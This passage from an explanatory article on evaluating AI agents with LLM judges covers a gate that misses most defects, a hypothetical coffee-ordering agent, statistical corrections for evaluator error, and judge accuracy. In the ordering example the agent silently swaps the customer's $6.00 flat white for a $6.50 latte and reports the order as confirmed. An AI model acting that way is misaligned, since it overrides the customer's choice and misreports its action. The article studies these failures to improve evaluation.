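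The gate didn't use the labels, so better ones would not have changed its verdicts. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not replied. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent replied and the judge wrote a note.

Judges can also identify an error without accounting for it in their scores. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which a judge named the main error in a student's mathematics but still gave too high a mark.

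Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defects and the system then discards what it found. The system certainly discards these findings, because of how the company built the gate. The evidence that the judge often detects the defects is weaker, because nobody compared its notes with the defects that people had confirmed.

A separate check suggests that many of the notes were false alarms. Two people labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and together they found defects in 16. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. At that rate, it would have written notes on about 46 of the 80, including at least 30 in which neither person saw a defect. Each person missed defects that the other found, so some of those 30 might contain real defects. But a team whose gate failed every conversation with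 a note could still block many good ones.

### A defect spread over four messages

In one of the generated conversations, the customer asks what the total is for a flat white, then how much caffeine it contains, then whether it is stronger than a latte. The last message, "ok cool, just confirm my order," refers to the flat white from three messages earlier. Zhang and colleagues use this conversation to illustrate an agent that loses track of what it last offered, or changes the price without saying so.

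Suppose the agent quotes $6.00 for the flat white. After the customer asks about lattes, it replaces the drink in the cart with a $6.50 latte, places the order and replies, "Your order is confirmed." Each reply is reasonable by itself. The defect is that the agent ordered a different drink from the one the customer priced.

| Evaluator | What it compares | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the last exchange | The request to confirm and the reply | Pass |
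| Judge that reads every message | The first quote and the final reply | Pass, because the reply names no drink or price |
| Judge that also receives the cart | The flat white at $6.00 and the latte at $6.50 | Fail, if it makes the comparison |
| Code that reads the cart | The item and price last shown to the customer, and those in the order | Fail |

Reading more of the conversation helps here only if the evaluator also has the state of the cart. Zhang and colleagues propose, but did not test, giving the judge the cart as it stood before and after each turn or letting it call the agent's own cart tool.

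The judge may not need much more material. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on text, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source still found 98% of the errors it found with the whole source. For the coffee order, the relevant part would be two versions of the cart and the price the agent quoted.

### Correcting a defect rate

If a team knows how often an evaluator errs, it can estimate the true defect rate from the rate the evaluator reports. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening. It uses two properties of the evaluator:

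- Sensitivity is the share of defective conversations that it flags.
- Specificity is the share of good conversations that it passes.

The flagged conversations are a mixture of real defects and false alarms:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

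Suppose an evaluator with 20% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 100 of 1,000 conversations. The estimated true defect rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.20 + 0.95 − 1), or 33%. If 333 conversations are defective, the evaluator catches about 67 of them and wrongly flags about 33 of the 667 good ones, which together account for the 100 flags.

The answer depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Calculation | Estimated true rate |
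|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 ÷ 0.20 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.05 ÷ 0.15 | 33% |
| 90% | 0 ÷ 0.10 | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues calculate that when a gate reports a 10% defect rate, the true rate could be three to six times as high. They present this as a rough illustration. They assumed a specificity of 95% to 100% rather than measuring it, and if it were 90%, every flag could be a false alarm. Their sensitivity figure, about 20%, is also based on recurring problems, whereas the formula needs the share of defective conversations or turns that the gate flags.

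The correction fails for the second batch, where the gate reported no defects. With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 100%, it estimates the true rate as 0 ÷ 0.20, or 0%, although people had confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reported rate of zero gives no information about the true rate.

That is correct for Lumivate's gate, but only because its verdict does not depend on quality. If a gate did catch 20% of defective conversations, zero failures in 100 would be useful evidence. Its reported failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3.7%, so the true defect rate would be at most about 18% (3.7% ÷ 0.20).

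The formula can fail even when the gate's failure rate is above zero. In the earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 32% because the agent did not reply. If the agent failed to reply equally often in conversations with and without other defects, the gate's sensitivity to those defects was 0.32 and its specificity was 0.68. The denominator is then 0.32 + 0.68 − 1 = 0, so the formula is undefined.

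Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this denominator, Youden's J, as a warning sign. The closer J is to zero, the more a small error in the measured sensitivity or specificity distorts the estimate. J can also change with the model under test. When one judge marked biology answers, J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. A company that replaces the model behind its agent therefore has to measure its evaluator's sensitivity and specificity again.

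Such measurements need labels from people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through a case where a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. In that case, about 200 labelled examples are enough to estimate the true rate to within a range of ten percentage points.

### Judges that score each step as it happens

Zhang and colleagues measured how many defects automatic evaluation missed, but not how often the judge's notes were right. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, did the reverse. They had judges review agents' runs on τ-bench's retail tasks and on data-analysis tasks, one step at a time. A judge saw the list of tools and the conversation up to that step, but not what happened next, as if it were monitoring a live conversation.

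A judge explained each error it flagged. Data scientists who could see the whole trace then sorted the 1,131 explanations into three classes. The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Judge | Flags | Right step, sound reason | Right step, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
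| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

In about a quarter of their flags, even the better judges pointed to the right step but gave a poor reason. Comparing only their pass-or-fail verdicts with people's would count those flags as correct, but a developer who followed the explanation could fix the wrong thing. The misfiled notes in the ordering study could also mislead a developer in this way, though there the label was wrong and the explanation may have been right.

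People reviewed only what the judges had flagged, as in Procedure-Aware Evaluation, but the counts still allow a comparison of missed errors. GPT-OSS-120B with high effort flagged 362 steps that people agreed were errors, and Qwen3 flagged 216. Qwen3 therefore missed at least 146 errors that GPT-OSS-120B found, although it looks slightly more accurate in the table.

### Evaluating without a reference

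The company's rubric for the ordering agent left out half of the problems that people later found. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for developers, advises teams to read traces before they write a detailed rubric, since reviewers who work from a fixed checklist tend to overlook anything that is not on it. It also recommends a separate judge for each type of failure. For the ordering agent, one check could be whether the customer confirmed before the agent placed the order. Another, which code could mostly handle, could be whether the order matched the last cart the customer saw.

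Zhang and colleagues predict that new categories would correct the labels on failures the judge already notices, but would catch few of the defects that span several turns unless the judge also receives the cart. They leave testing this to others.

A verdict also has to lead to some action. hamel.dev suggests separating the checks that should block a release from those that report tolerable faults. The team needs to know a check's false alarm rate before letting it block a release, because even a low rate can make most flags wrong when defects are rare. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each flag, but not if each one stops a release.

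Sending the judge's verdict straight back to the agent is even riskier. When Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its text on the advice of a judge that was not given the instructions, the share of requirements the text met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without advice raised the share to 87%. Pisupati and colleagues let a judge trigger a retry of an agent's step. The only statistically significant improvement was small, and it came when the judge's prompt included 20 critiques that people had approved.

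People also have to read conversations that the evaluator passed. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week, and hamel.dev advises including some random ones in every batch, because flagged conversations contain only the kinds of failure that the evaluator can already detect. A small sample can expose a gate like Lumivate's. If 5% of passed conversations are defective, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one defective conversation. The conversations should come from real customers where possible, since generated ones can reveal a type of failure but not how common it is.
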